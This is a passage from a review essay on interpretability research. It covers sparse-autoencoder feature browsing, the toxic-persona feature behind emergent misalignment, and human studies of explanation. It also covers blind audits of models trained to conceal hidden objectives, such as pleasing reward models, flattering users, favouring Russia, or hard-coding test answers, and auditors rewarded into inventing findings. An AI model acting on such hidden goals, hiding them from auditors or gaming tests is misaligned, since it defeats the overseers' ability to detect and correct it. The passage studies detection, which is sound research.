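They calculated this separately for each of the four kinds of name and kept the lowest score. A feature that scored 0.9 for players and 0.1 for songs would get at most 0.1. They also excluded features that fire on more than 2% of ordinary tokens. The top feature for known names fires on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". With the subtraction reversed, the top feature for unknown names fires on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

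To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. It sometimes declined to answer. It declined almost every time when they added the "unknown" direction to its activations, and much less often when they removed that direction from its weights. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent an answer about a player who doesn't exist.

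The removal is the more convincing result, because the additions were about twice the normal size of the activations, and additions that large could have side effects. The researchers used random features as a control for this. The results were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

A simpler method could have found at least part of this. The researchers had labelled the names before they ranked any features, so they could have trained a linear probe on the same labels. Earlier in 2024, Daniela Gottesman and Mor Geva had shown that probes on a name's activations could estimate how accurately a model would answer questions about it. The newer findings are that one direction works for players, films, cities and songs, and that it affects refusals. A probe's direction might have done both, but the refusal experiment compared the features only with random ones.

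### Personas behind emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tried to explain it by comparing the model's features before and after fine-tuning.

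Researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o, then ran the original model and nine misaligned versions on the same 44 prompts. They ranked the features by how much their average activation rose in the misaligned versions and took the top 1,000. They then steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of its answers incoherent. They interpreted the ten in detail only after this filtering.

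The feature with the strongest effect had ranked tenth. Its top-activating examples are mostly toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and it also fires on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role. The researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The researchers suggest that training on bad answers strengthens a character who would give them, along with that character's other habits.

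When only 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, while the misalignment score on the researchers' main test was still 0%. That score rose as they added more bad data.

One part of the study is closer to browsing, although nobody found these features by opening pages at random. The researchers ranked the features again using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts chosen to bring out bad behaviour. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. At a minute a page, someone could read that list in under two hours, and they would probably notice a page full of villains. This is good evidence for reading a short list without a hypothesis, although the researchers already knew which features they hoped to see on it.

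Wang and colleagues say they made progress faster with SAEs than with simpler methods, but they don't report how long either took. Someone could also have come up with the persona explanation without an SAE, by reading the thinking that OpenAI's reasoning models write out before they answer. After similar training, these models sometimes wrote about playing a "bad boy" or another character.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, who started from activations without relying on a single SAE feature. They found that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction. A direction found this way has no dashboard, so a researcher would still have to work out what it represents, perhaps by reading the texts that score highest on it.

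Wang and colleagues admit that their case was fairly easy. They knew what behaviour they were looking for, a language model could grade it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. Their explanation is also incomplete, since no single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviours seen in any of the fine-tuned models.

A later study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), improves the comparison by setting the misaligned model against one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field. If both have learned from medical advice, for instance, a general feature for medicine should rise in both and cancel out. The researchers take the 200 features that rose most in each field, then choose among them by hand from their descriptions, which depends on the kind of judgement that browsing is supposed to develop.

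### Two discoveries from 2026

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for differences between models without choosing a behaviour first. A crosscoder is like an SAE, but it learns one dictionary for two models. An ordinary crosscoder favours features that the models share, because a shared feature can reduce the reconstruction error for both. The researchers therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model and shared the rest.

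Researchers compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, used automated methods to describe the features, and tested the features by steering the models with them. One feature reserved for Qwen controls how closely its answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's line, and steering with it turned censorship on and off. Adding a Llama feature made the model assert American superiority, but subtracting it had no interpretable effect. In a second comparison, the researchers found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text.

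Of the recent cases, this is the closest to open-ended browsing, because the shortlist contained whatever the crosscoder had assigned to one model, and the researchers didn't have to specify politics or copyright in advance. An ordinary crosscoder, which they tested for comparison, found only a single, less exclusive version of the Communist Party feature. In tests on artificial data, the new design recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model but usually raised more false alarms. The researchers consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking one too many.

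The censorship was already known, however. Many people who tried DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025 noticed that it avoided questions about Tiananmen Square, and asking Qwen and Llama the same political questions would have revealed a similar difference. It is encouraging that the method can find a real difference without a prompt about it, but the result doesn't show that it finds what people would otherwise miss.

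The other discovery is more surprising and less certain. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines Pleiades, a model that can help detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire traced most of the classifier's performance to nine SAE features, all tracking fragment length. The company had expected methylation, a chemical change to DNA, to matter most, because earlier research had linked methylation to the disease.

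Goodfire then built a simple classifier from fragment lengths alone and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. It scored 0.78, where guessing would score 0.5, while a classifier based on methylation scored 0.55. With so few people, the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.56 to 0.95 and 0.29 to 0.79). Goodfire acknowledges that length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease.

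Probes had also shown that the model represents both fragment length and methylation. The SAE helped Goodfire work out which of them the classifier relied on. Cancer researchers already use fragment length, so someone could have tried it for Alzheimer's without examining a model's internals. But they would have had many other signals to try.

### Why a poor detector can be a good source of ideas

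*Position*, by Kenny Peng and colleagues, separates known concepts from unknown ones and suggests why SAEs do worse than simpler methods on the known ones. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a concept than the original activations do, so a probe on the original activations has an advantage. Prompting steers models well because developers train them to follow instructions. To discover unknown concepts, a researcher needs a list of candidates, which an SAE's dictionary provides.

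A feature on that list can be useful even if it is unreliable. One that fires on only half of the headlines that mention surprise would be a poor detector, but it could still prompt someone to ask whether surprise attracts readers. They could then have a language model mark every headline that mentions surprise and compare the click rates, without using the feature again. If the idea is wrong, the comparison should expose it, but it can't reveal ideas that the dictionary never suggested.

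Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher can't say in advance that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. By this definition, fragment length was an unknown concept for Goodfire. Their argument therefore offers less support for the hope that browsing will reveal ideas foreign to human thought. *Position* also accepts that some researchers may think the most important problems involve known concepts, in which case the distinction between known and unknown concepts gives them little reason to work on SAEs.

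A language model can also read the same texts and suggest hypotheses, so researchers have to compare its hypotheses with those from the dictionary.

### Hypotheses about headlines, reviews and speeches

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, using three collections of text. Each had a different outcome to predict: which of two headlines got more clicks, how many stars a restaurant review gave, and which party a speaker in the US Congress belonged to.

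The researchers trained a small SAE on the texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise each text's content. They then used a regression to select the 20 features that together best predicted the outcome, and GPT-4o described each feature from examples. These descriptions served as the hypotheses. In the final test, GPT-4o mini marked which new texts matched each description. A hypothesis counted as a success if it still helped predict the outcome when the other 19 were in the same regression, with a strict threshold of p < 0.0025 to allow for the 20 tests.

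The baselines were BERTopic, which groups texts by topic; HypoGeniC, which uses a language model to propose hypotheses from labelled examples; and NLParam, which trains a small network to predict the outcome and uses a language model to describe the network's units. The table gives the number of successful hypotheses out of 20 for each collection, and the cost of the run on speeches.

| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total out of 60 | Cost for speeches |
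|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock were 16 percentage points more likely to win than those that didn't, and headlines with a question for the reader were 12 points less likely. Movva and colleagues checked whether their hypotheses were new. A previous study had used a language model to find five hypotheses about the same headlines, which together scored 0.59 at predicting the winner. Adding the 15 from the SAE raised the score to 0.70, and all 15 still helped predict the winner after accounting for the earlier five.

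This comparison is the strongest evidence that SAE features can suggest hypotheses other methods miss, because it counts failures as well as successes and tests every method the same way. The advantage is smaller on some measures. HypoGeniC's hypotheses predicted restaurant ratings slightly better overall, though some nearly restated the question, such as whether the reviewer was disappointed. On the speeches, BERTopic cost about 2 cents per successful hypothesis, compared with 9 cents for the SAE, although a cut-down version of the SAE method cost only $0.15 in total.

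The final test matters because a feature's description may predict much less than the feature does. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without something, ignoring its sign. For an outcome between 0 and 1, Movva and colleagues prove that

|S(description) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − m) / q

Here m is the lower of the description's precision and recall when compared with the feature, and q is the smaller of two shares: texts without the described concept and texts on which the feature is inactive. Both shares are usually close to 1. If a feature has S = 0.20, with m = 0.9 and q = 0.95, the right-hand side is about 0.105, so the description's S must be at least 0.095. With the 64% and 50% that Huang and colleagues found for neuron descriptions, the right-hand side is at least 0.5, which makes the guarantee useless.

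The baselines might do better today. To limit costs, Movva and colleagues gave HypoGeniC and NLParam at most 20,000 training texts, although the review and speech datasets each had over 100,000. Newer language models can also read much more at once than GPT-4o could. Still, the later *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also reports an advantage for SAEs, which found larger differences between sets of text than language-model readers did, at between an eighth and a half of the cost. One difference was that Grok-4 asked users for further context much more often than GPT-5 did.

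Selecting features on all the texts at once can also hide patterns. If questions attract readers to sports headlines but put them off political ones, the effects could cancel out. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) modifies the selection step so that researchers can account for such differences. They must specify what to divide the texts by, so the method relies more on their knowledge of the subject and less on undirected search.

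### The hours nobody reports

In all the SAE cases, researchers used software to score, select or separate the features before reading them closely. These cases are good evidence that reading a shortlist with an open mind is useful, but weak evidence that clicking through random features is. Anthropic's usual practice is similar. According to a June 2026 update, its researchers find transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly, then investigate the important features active in them. Even a short transcript can involve thousands of activations or more, and many of the features are boring.

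Published discoveries also make browsing look more productive than it is, because someone who spends a month reading dashboards and finds nothing rarely writes a paper about it. Suppose 50 researchers each browse for 100 hours and two of them make a discovery. Readers would see the two successes but not the 48 unsuccessful attempts, which bring the rate down to one discovery per 2,500 hours. If another 50 researchers spent the same time reading transcripts and made five discoveries, browsing would be the worse use of time, even though both of its discoveries were real.

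Browsing could also be more useful than the published work suggests, because companies may keep some discoveries private and researchers may not mention that something they saw on a dashboard helped them recognise a problem sooner. The published cases can therefore show that exploration sometimes works, but not how often.

A fair count would start before anyone knew whether the exploration had succeeded. Researchers would record their hours, the features they opened, and every idea they tested, including those that failed. They would add a share of the compute used to train the SAE, which is small for Movva and colleagues' method but large for a dictionary of millions of features. They would also decide in advance what counted as a discovery. A reasonable rule would require it to pass a test on new data and require someone outside the project to confirm that it wasn't already known.

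The count would also need comparison groups with the same question and the same number of hours. For emergent misalignment, one group could read features in random order, another could read them ranked by how much they had changed, and a third could have only the model's answers and its training data. If the ranked group did best and the random group did worst, the benefit would come mainly from the ranking. Participants must not have heard of the toxic persona, so researchers would now need a model with a different, unexplained behaviour.

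## Whether people who see explanations understand more

Someone who browses features for months without making a discovery may still get better at predicting what a model will do, or may only become more confident. Psychologists have measured this gap between confidence and ability for everyday objects, and a few researchers have looked for it in people who study neural networks.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

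In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood 48 everyday things, such as zippers and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. After rating the items, they wrote step-by-step causal explanations of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Then they rated their understanding again.

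People rated their own understanding lower after they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. Researchers have since reported it in experts as well as novices.

One possible cause of the drop in ratings is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works but only wants to know how to pair it with a phone. If people first rate how well they can use something and then rate how well they understand its mechanism, part of the drop comes from answering a different question.

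Dashboard users can also confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. A user who can find the Star Wars feature and turn it up until the model writes about Jedi knows how to use it, but may know very little about what activates it or what later layers do with it. This is only an analogy, and we can't infer from how far people's ratings of their own understanding dropped for zippers how far they would drop for features. The method transfers better. Researchers could ask people how well they understand a feature, have them predict which unseen passages will activate it, and then ask again.

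### Illusions in research that uses AI

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett apply the idea to scientists. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that AI tools could lead science to produce more while understanding less. They expect three illusions:

- **Explanatory depth.** A scientist has an AI model that predicts something with 97% accuracy, and thinks they understand it much better than they do.
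- **Exploratory breadth.** Scientists think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test.
- **Objectivity.** Scientists think a tool has no point of view, or represents every point of view, when it reflects its developers and training data.

The illusion of explanatory depth applies fairly directly to dashboards, because language models write most of the labels. Messeri and Crockett cite studies in which people who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for their own knowledge, and in which students who answered test questions with help from AI overestimated what they knew. A researcher who reads 500 automated descriptions in an afternoon could easily make the same mistake.

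The illusion of exploratory breadth needs some adapting to apply to feature browsing. A reader of dashboards might take the dictionary for a full list of what the model represents, although Gemma's dictionaries had no single feature for harmful intent. The illusion of objectivity applies least well. People chose the texts, the dictionary size and the labelling model, but Messeri and Crockett worry mainly that science might lose social perspectives.

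Their paper is an argument that draws on other people's experiments. It doesn't measure whether scientists who use AI understand less, and it leaves open how well expertise protects them.

### Predicting what a network responds to

Before SAEs, researchers often studied image classifiers with feature visualisations, synthetic images optimised to activate one unit of the network. (These "features" are not SAE features.) *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such images help people predict what the units of InceptionV1 respond to. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine at the opposite extreme, then chose which of two new photographs also strongly activates it. The reference images were sometimes synthetic and sometimes real photographs, much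 like the top-activating examples on a dashboard.

In the main experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. If people either know the answer or guess between two options, their accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/2, where k is the share of answers they know. On that assumption, participants would have known 64% of the answers with synthetic images and 84% with photographs. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident and 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

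This supports browsing, because examples improved people's predictions and their confidence rose with their accuracy. But Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by choosing photographs from the two extremes of each unit's range. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. The researchers were often surprised that participants had picked the right image, and couldn't say how they had done it. People can apparently learn to predict a unit's response without an interpretation they could write down, which is roughly what researchers mean by intuition.

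In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found worse results on a harder task. They took photographs that strongly activate a unit and made two copies of each, covering a different part of each copy with a square. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Without reference images, they were right 60% of the time, better than chance, perhaps because they could guess that covering the main object matters more. With reference images of any kind, they were right 66% to 68% of the time. By the same formula, the share of answers they knew rose from 20% to about a third.

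The test with covered photographs comes closer to measuring what researchers want to know about a feature. A person can learn to recognise the dog pictures that activate a unit without knowing whether it responds to the eyes or the whole face. Examples helped people much more with recognising which pictures activate a unit than with finding which part of a picture it responds to.

Units in larger networks were no easier for people to interpret. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people about units in nine image models. Participants who saw photographs answered correctly about 80% of the time, and did slightly worse on some of the newest models than on InceptionV1, the oldest. Accuracy dropped dramatically when the researchers made the task harder by using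 less extreme photographs. Someone who has seen only a unit's strongest examples may therefore have little idea what its ordinary activations mean.

Most participants in these experiments were ordinary people doing a task for money, but professionals can also be overconfident. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using two popular interpretability tools and surveyed another 197. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what their charts showed. The study is only indirect evidence about dashboards, because the tools explained predictions made from tables of data. Still, it suggests that technical training isn't enough to prevent overconfidence.

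### People reading SAE features

Some studies of SAE features don't ask people to make predictions. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students with no special knowledge of the field looked at features of image models and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" when asked whether each was interpretable. Using outside raters guards against researchers being too generous to their own features. But a "Yes" shows only that somebody saw a pattern, and people would also have said "Yes" to the song titles of BERT's neuron 221.

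In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the activations of an image model and chose two features, one for tree branches and one for water. Participants saw five bird photographs for each feature. A grid divided each photograph into 16 squares, and each square showed whether the feature's activation there was low, medium or high. Participants described what the feature responded to, then predicted the level for every square of ten new photographs.

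Most people named the features correctly but found it much harder to predict their activations. The average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.51 for the branches feature and 0.63 for the water feature, where 1 would be perfect. Google's model Gemma scored 0.66 and 0.88, although it was given only written captions of the squares. For the water feature, one participant could tell squares with low activation from those with medium activation but saw no difference between medium and high.

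The feature was completely inactive in six of the 20 test photographs. The seven of 16 participants who recognised all or nearly all of these had generally written more detailed descriptions. "Branches" is a correct name for the feature, but a reader also needs to know which branches activate it and how much of the square they must fill, and people who browse dashboards usually stop at the name.

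The scores probably overstate how well the average reader predicts, because Chiaburu and colleagues started with 21 people and excluded those whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague. The study also had no group that made predictions without seeing the examples, so it does not show how much the examples helped.

### Tools that narrow the search

Some recent tools replace free browsing with a search for a chosen concept. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in which the user types a concept and gets a list of the layers and features whose automated descriptions match it best. The user can then test a feature on new sentences and steer the model with it. The tool also highlights passages that activate a feature strongly but don't resemble its description. In one example, a feature described as about plants also fired on "plant" meaning a factory.

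Such warnings could prevent some false interpretations. But the search depends on the descriptions, so it will miss features whose descriptions are bad, such as the Italian feature that GPT-4o mislabelled.

Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz on 12 students, most of whom understood SAEs well. The students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to negative emotions and another 20 to explore a topic of their choice. They gave the tool average ratings between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5, and many said they had discovered things they weren't looking for. The researchers report only ratings and interviews, with no comparison to another tool. They could have checked the students' choices by running each feature on new sentences about anger, grief and happiness.

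In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues start from a prepared list, such as 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, and show only the features that match. They argue that showing every feature is confusing because many are poor, and that two-dimensional maps can put unrelated features side by side. This is a reasonable criticism of maps like the one of Gemma's 16,384 features, but the paper reports no user study.

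SAEfarer, a tool for studying models that sort texts into categories, lets users narrow their search without naming a concept. It can rank features by how often the model makes mistakes on the texts that activate them. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) had five PhD students use it for 30 minutes to explore a model that sorts news articles. The students gave it an average score of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as "Good". The researchers had used practice questions to check that the students could read the charts, but they did not score the students' conclusions about the features.

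The interviews are more informative than the score. The tool showed only short snippets of each article, and pasting a snippet into the test box didn't always reproduce the feature's activation, because the rest of the article had influenced it. When a feature seemed to cause mistakes, students sometimes couldn't tell whether the model or the dataset's label was wrong. Kerrigan and colleagues conclude that users need better ways to check their own understanding.

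Good ratings are still useful to people who build tools, since people tend to avoid tools they find confusing. But they are weak evidence of understanding. Rozenblit and Keil's participants were also satisfied with their understanding of zippers at first, and became less satisfied after they had to explain how one works.

### Skill that takes months

A researcher who values browsing could reply that these studies are far too short. Giving beginners a few scans for 25 minutes wouldn't show whether people can learn to read X-rays. The 2023 study of nine image models barred people from taking part twice because learning would have biased the results, and Kerrigan and colleagues say they did not assess how people would use their tool over longer periods. Intuition is also supposed to help researchers think of good hypotheses and recognise artefacts, but none of these studies tested that.

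Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between lay people and participants who knew about this kind of network, which is the closest thing to evidence against the reply. This evidence is weak because the experiment had only 23 participants, anyone familiar with the networks counted as an expert, and accuracy with photographs was already around 90%, which left experts little room to do better.

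The reply is plausible, but it depends on feedback. A radiologist who sees a suspicious shadow often finds out later whether it was a tumour. In 2009, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed that people can develop it only where there are regular patterns and they have a chance to learn them, which includes quick and clear feedback. Someone who opens a dashboard, thinks "legal text" and moves on gets no feedback. After a year of this, they could mainly have become faster at naming features. Jack Lindsey's team, by contrast, constantly gets feedback from its experiments.

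Dashboards could give feedback by hiding half of a page's passages, having the reader guess which ones activate the feature, and then revealing the answers. This would take perhaps a minute per feature and would let readers practice as they browse.

### A test of intuition

A study could check whether browsing builds skill by testing people before and after 12 weeks of it. Researchers could recruit 120 people who know how language models work but have never used feature dashboards, and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would browse freely for three hours a week. Another would browse the same dashboards with half the passages hidden, so they have to predict before they see the answers. The control group would spend the same time reading the model's outputs and trying prompts, because people might improve just by spending 36 hours with a model.

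Everyone takes a test at the start and another at the end, both on features that nobody has seen before. For each feature, they look at a dashboard and say which of two new passages activates it more. The pairs should include passages that activate the feature weakly, passages from other sources, and passages that fit its apparent meaning but don't activate it. Some dashboards should come from a randomised copy of the model, to see whether people with browsing experience can spot them. A separate part should measure whether people come up with better ideas. Participants could see a strange behaviour of the model and propose three explanations, which researchers who don't know each participant's group would then test.

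Participants should also say how sure they are of each answer. The Brier score combines confidence with accuracy. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability of being right and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Suppose a participant is 70% sure of every answer before the 12 weeks and gets 65% right. Afterwards, they are 85% sure and get 68% right:

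before: 0.65 × 0.3² + 0.35 × 0.7² = 0.230

after: 0.68 × 0.15² + 0.32 × 0.85² ≈ 0.247

This person learned something, since their accuracy rose by three points. But their confidence rose by 15 points, so their score got worse. Someone who guessed every answer and said they were 50% sure would get almost the same score, 0.25.

The main result would be how much more each browsing group improved than the control group. Suppose people's changes in accuracy have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, which is plausible for a test of 100 questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point advantage at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

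2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (8/5)² ≈ 40 people

The study would take 4,320 hours of participants' time, not counting the tests. The 16 people in Chiaburu and colleagues' results spent about seven hours in total. At the $25 an hour that Kerrigan and colleagues paid, the 4,320 hours would cost $108,000, which an AI company could easily afford.

If free browsing builds intuition, the people who browsed freely should do better than the control group, especially at proposing explanations that survive testing. If it mainly builds false understanding, their confidence should rise more than their accuracy. If only the group that had to predict improves, researchers should keep browsing but make predictions as they do it.

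A quicker test would compare people already in the field who have browsed a lot with those who haven't. But a difference between them wouldn't show that browsing had caused it, because people with good intuition may enjoy browsing more and keep doing it for longer.

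## Blind tests of whether feature tools help find hidden behaviour

A blind audit tests whether exploring a model reveals something people would want to know about it, which is a broader test than asking them to guess which passages activate a feature. One group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden property, such as a goal. Investigators who haven't been told what the property is then study the model and report what they think it is. They can look wherever they like, so the search is nearly as open-ended as browsing, but the researchers who trained the model know the answer and can mark the reports.

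Both sides of the dispute should want such tests. Audits suit people who defend exploration because the investigators aren't given a concept to look for. Audits also suit Google DeepMind, which wants researchers to measure their progress on tasks, because they provide a score and a baseline, the success rate without the tool. If investigators find the secret in 50% of audits with feature dashboards and 35% without, the dashboards have added 15 percentage points.

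### The model that pleased its graders

In the best-known audit, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the goal of pleasing reward models, which score an AI's answers during training in place of human raters. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe the two stages of its training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). In the first, the model learned from text that included synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These range from harmless biases, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as disliking advice to see a doctor.

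The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An investigator who notices chocolate in an omelette recipe has therefore found only one of dozens of such habits, and not the secret, which is the reason for all of them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams who investigated the model found its objective. People can evidently uncover a goal that a model conceals, but four teams are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. The count also doesn't show which tools the successful teams needed.

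Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in earlier audits of this model depended crucially on access to its training data. When they had AI agents audit the same model, agents that could search only the first-stage text often tried a query like "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, without needing to look inside the model.

People can't repeat an audit once they know the secret, so Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the teams with AI agents later in 2025. Their agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the fake documents, but failed with an SAE trained on text without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that SAEs may work here mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating training data. That would be less of a problem for a company auditing its own model, since it has the data, than for an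 outside auditor, who usually doesn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suspect that an SAE could miss a concept that a model learned by combining hints from many documents.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

A test on one model can't show whether a tool works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattering every user and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

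For each behaviour, two versions of the model learned it from example conversations, and the other two learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown that behaviour. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. They used only examples of good answers for half of the models and added a penalty for confessing for the other half, which made those models harder to audit.

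The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most of the 13 set-ups it also had another tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Each set-up had 896 attempts, 16 at each of the 56 models. Because the token budget was fixed, the results measure how often agents found the hidden behaviour with each tool, not how quickly.

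Chatting alone uncovered the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools raised this rate without looking inside the model. The most successful, at 58.0%, removes the chat format and has the target continue plain texts from a varied batch supplied by a helper model. The second has the target write the user's next message (53.2%), and the third forces it to begin its answer with chosen words (51.6%).

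Five tools, including an SAE, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. These models had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On models with the stricter training, the five tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The SAE gave little benefit on any kind of model.

This was a limited test of features, though. The SAE tool ran the target on 50 generic prompts, listed the 50 most active features at each token, and used a language model to discard tokens where the features had no common theme. A feature for Russia may well stay inactive on a generic question, even in a model that favours Russia. Someone using a dashboard could instead type in a sentence about Ukraine and see which features activate. The dictionary also came from Goodfire's January 2025 release for the ordinary Llama model, so it couldn't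 have learned anything from the planted behaviours. Bricken's agents had failed in a similar situation.

The SAE did help with one model, which is sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws come up. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, whose output included features for AI governance and criticism of government. If the SAE were useless, a gap this large in its favour would still occur in about one comparison in 130, and there were 56 models in which it could have happened. But the features match the hidden behaviour so closely that luck is an unlikely explanation. However, this was one of the 12 models the researchers had used while developing their tools, and three other tools succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on it.

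### Evidence the agent couldn't use

While building the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output, on its own, gave information about the secret. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

When the agent had to write its own texts for the target to continue, it wrote none in two thirds of its attempts, which helps explain why a helper model made such a difference. Other tools distracted the agent. Steering the target towards honesty, for example, often made it claim misbehaviour it didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. It succeeded only 22.3% of the time with this tool.

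The remaining problem, failing to interpret a useful feature, is the most relevant to browsing. One of the models responds to impossible programming problems by writing code that just returns the answers the tests expect, and presents it as a complete solution. The SAE output included a strong hint, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't work out what it meant.

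Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but coming up with the right one is hard. Intuition is supposed to help with the hard part. A person who had read thousands of dashboards might have wondered why that feature was active and asked the model to solve some contest problems. AuditBench had no human investigators, so it can't show whether such experience helps. This would be easy to test by showing the same SAE output to experienced and inexperienced people and having each write down ten guesses.

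Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and the researchers think the gap may narrow with more capable agents. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Haiku 4.5 by having it practise auditing models with secrets. It then matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 at this, and the skill carried over to AuditBench's models.

The first two reward schemes taught the auditor to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Results improved when a judge compared pairs of audits and the practice targets included some with no secret. The best auditor ran controlled experiments, varying the scenario to see how the target's answers changed instead of pressing it to reveal its secret.

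AuditBench does not test whether an auditor raises false alarms, because every target model has a hidden behaviour and wrong guesses are not penalised. An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours could name any ten and be right 71% of the time, which is better than the tested agent did with any tool. An auditor of a real model also has to recognise when there is nothing to report.

### Reading activations as sentences

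Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) works on the same principle as an SAE but replaces the list of features with a written description. Let h be the target model's activations at one token. One language model, V, writes a description of h. Another, R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild h from it. Training minimises the average of

loss = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Both V and R start as copies of the target. At first V writes nonsense, because it has never had to describe activations, so the researchers first train it on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then reward V more the better R reconstructs the activations. The finished NLAs captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

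The formula doesn't require descriptions to be true, and many contain made-up claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a royal chronicle that the text didn't mention. This kind of error is typical, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions are more reliable about themes than about details. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Further training didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

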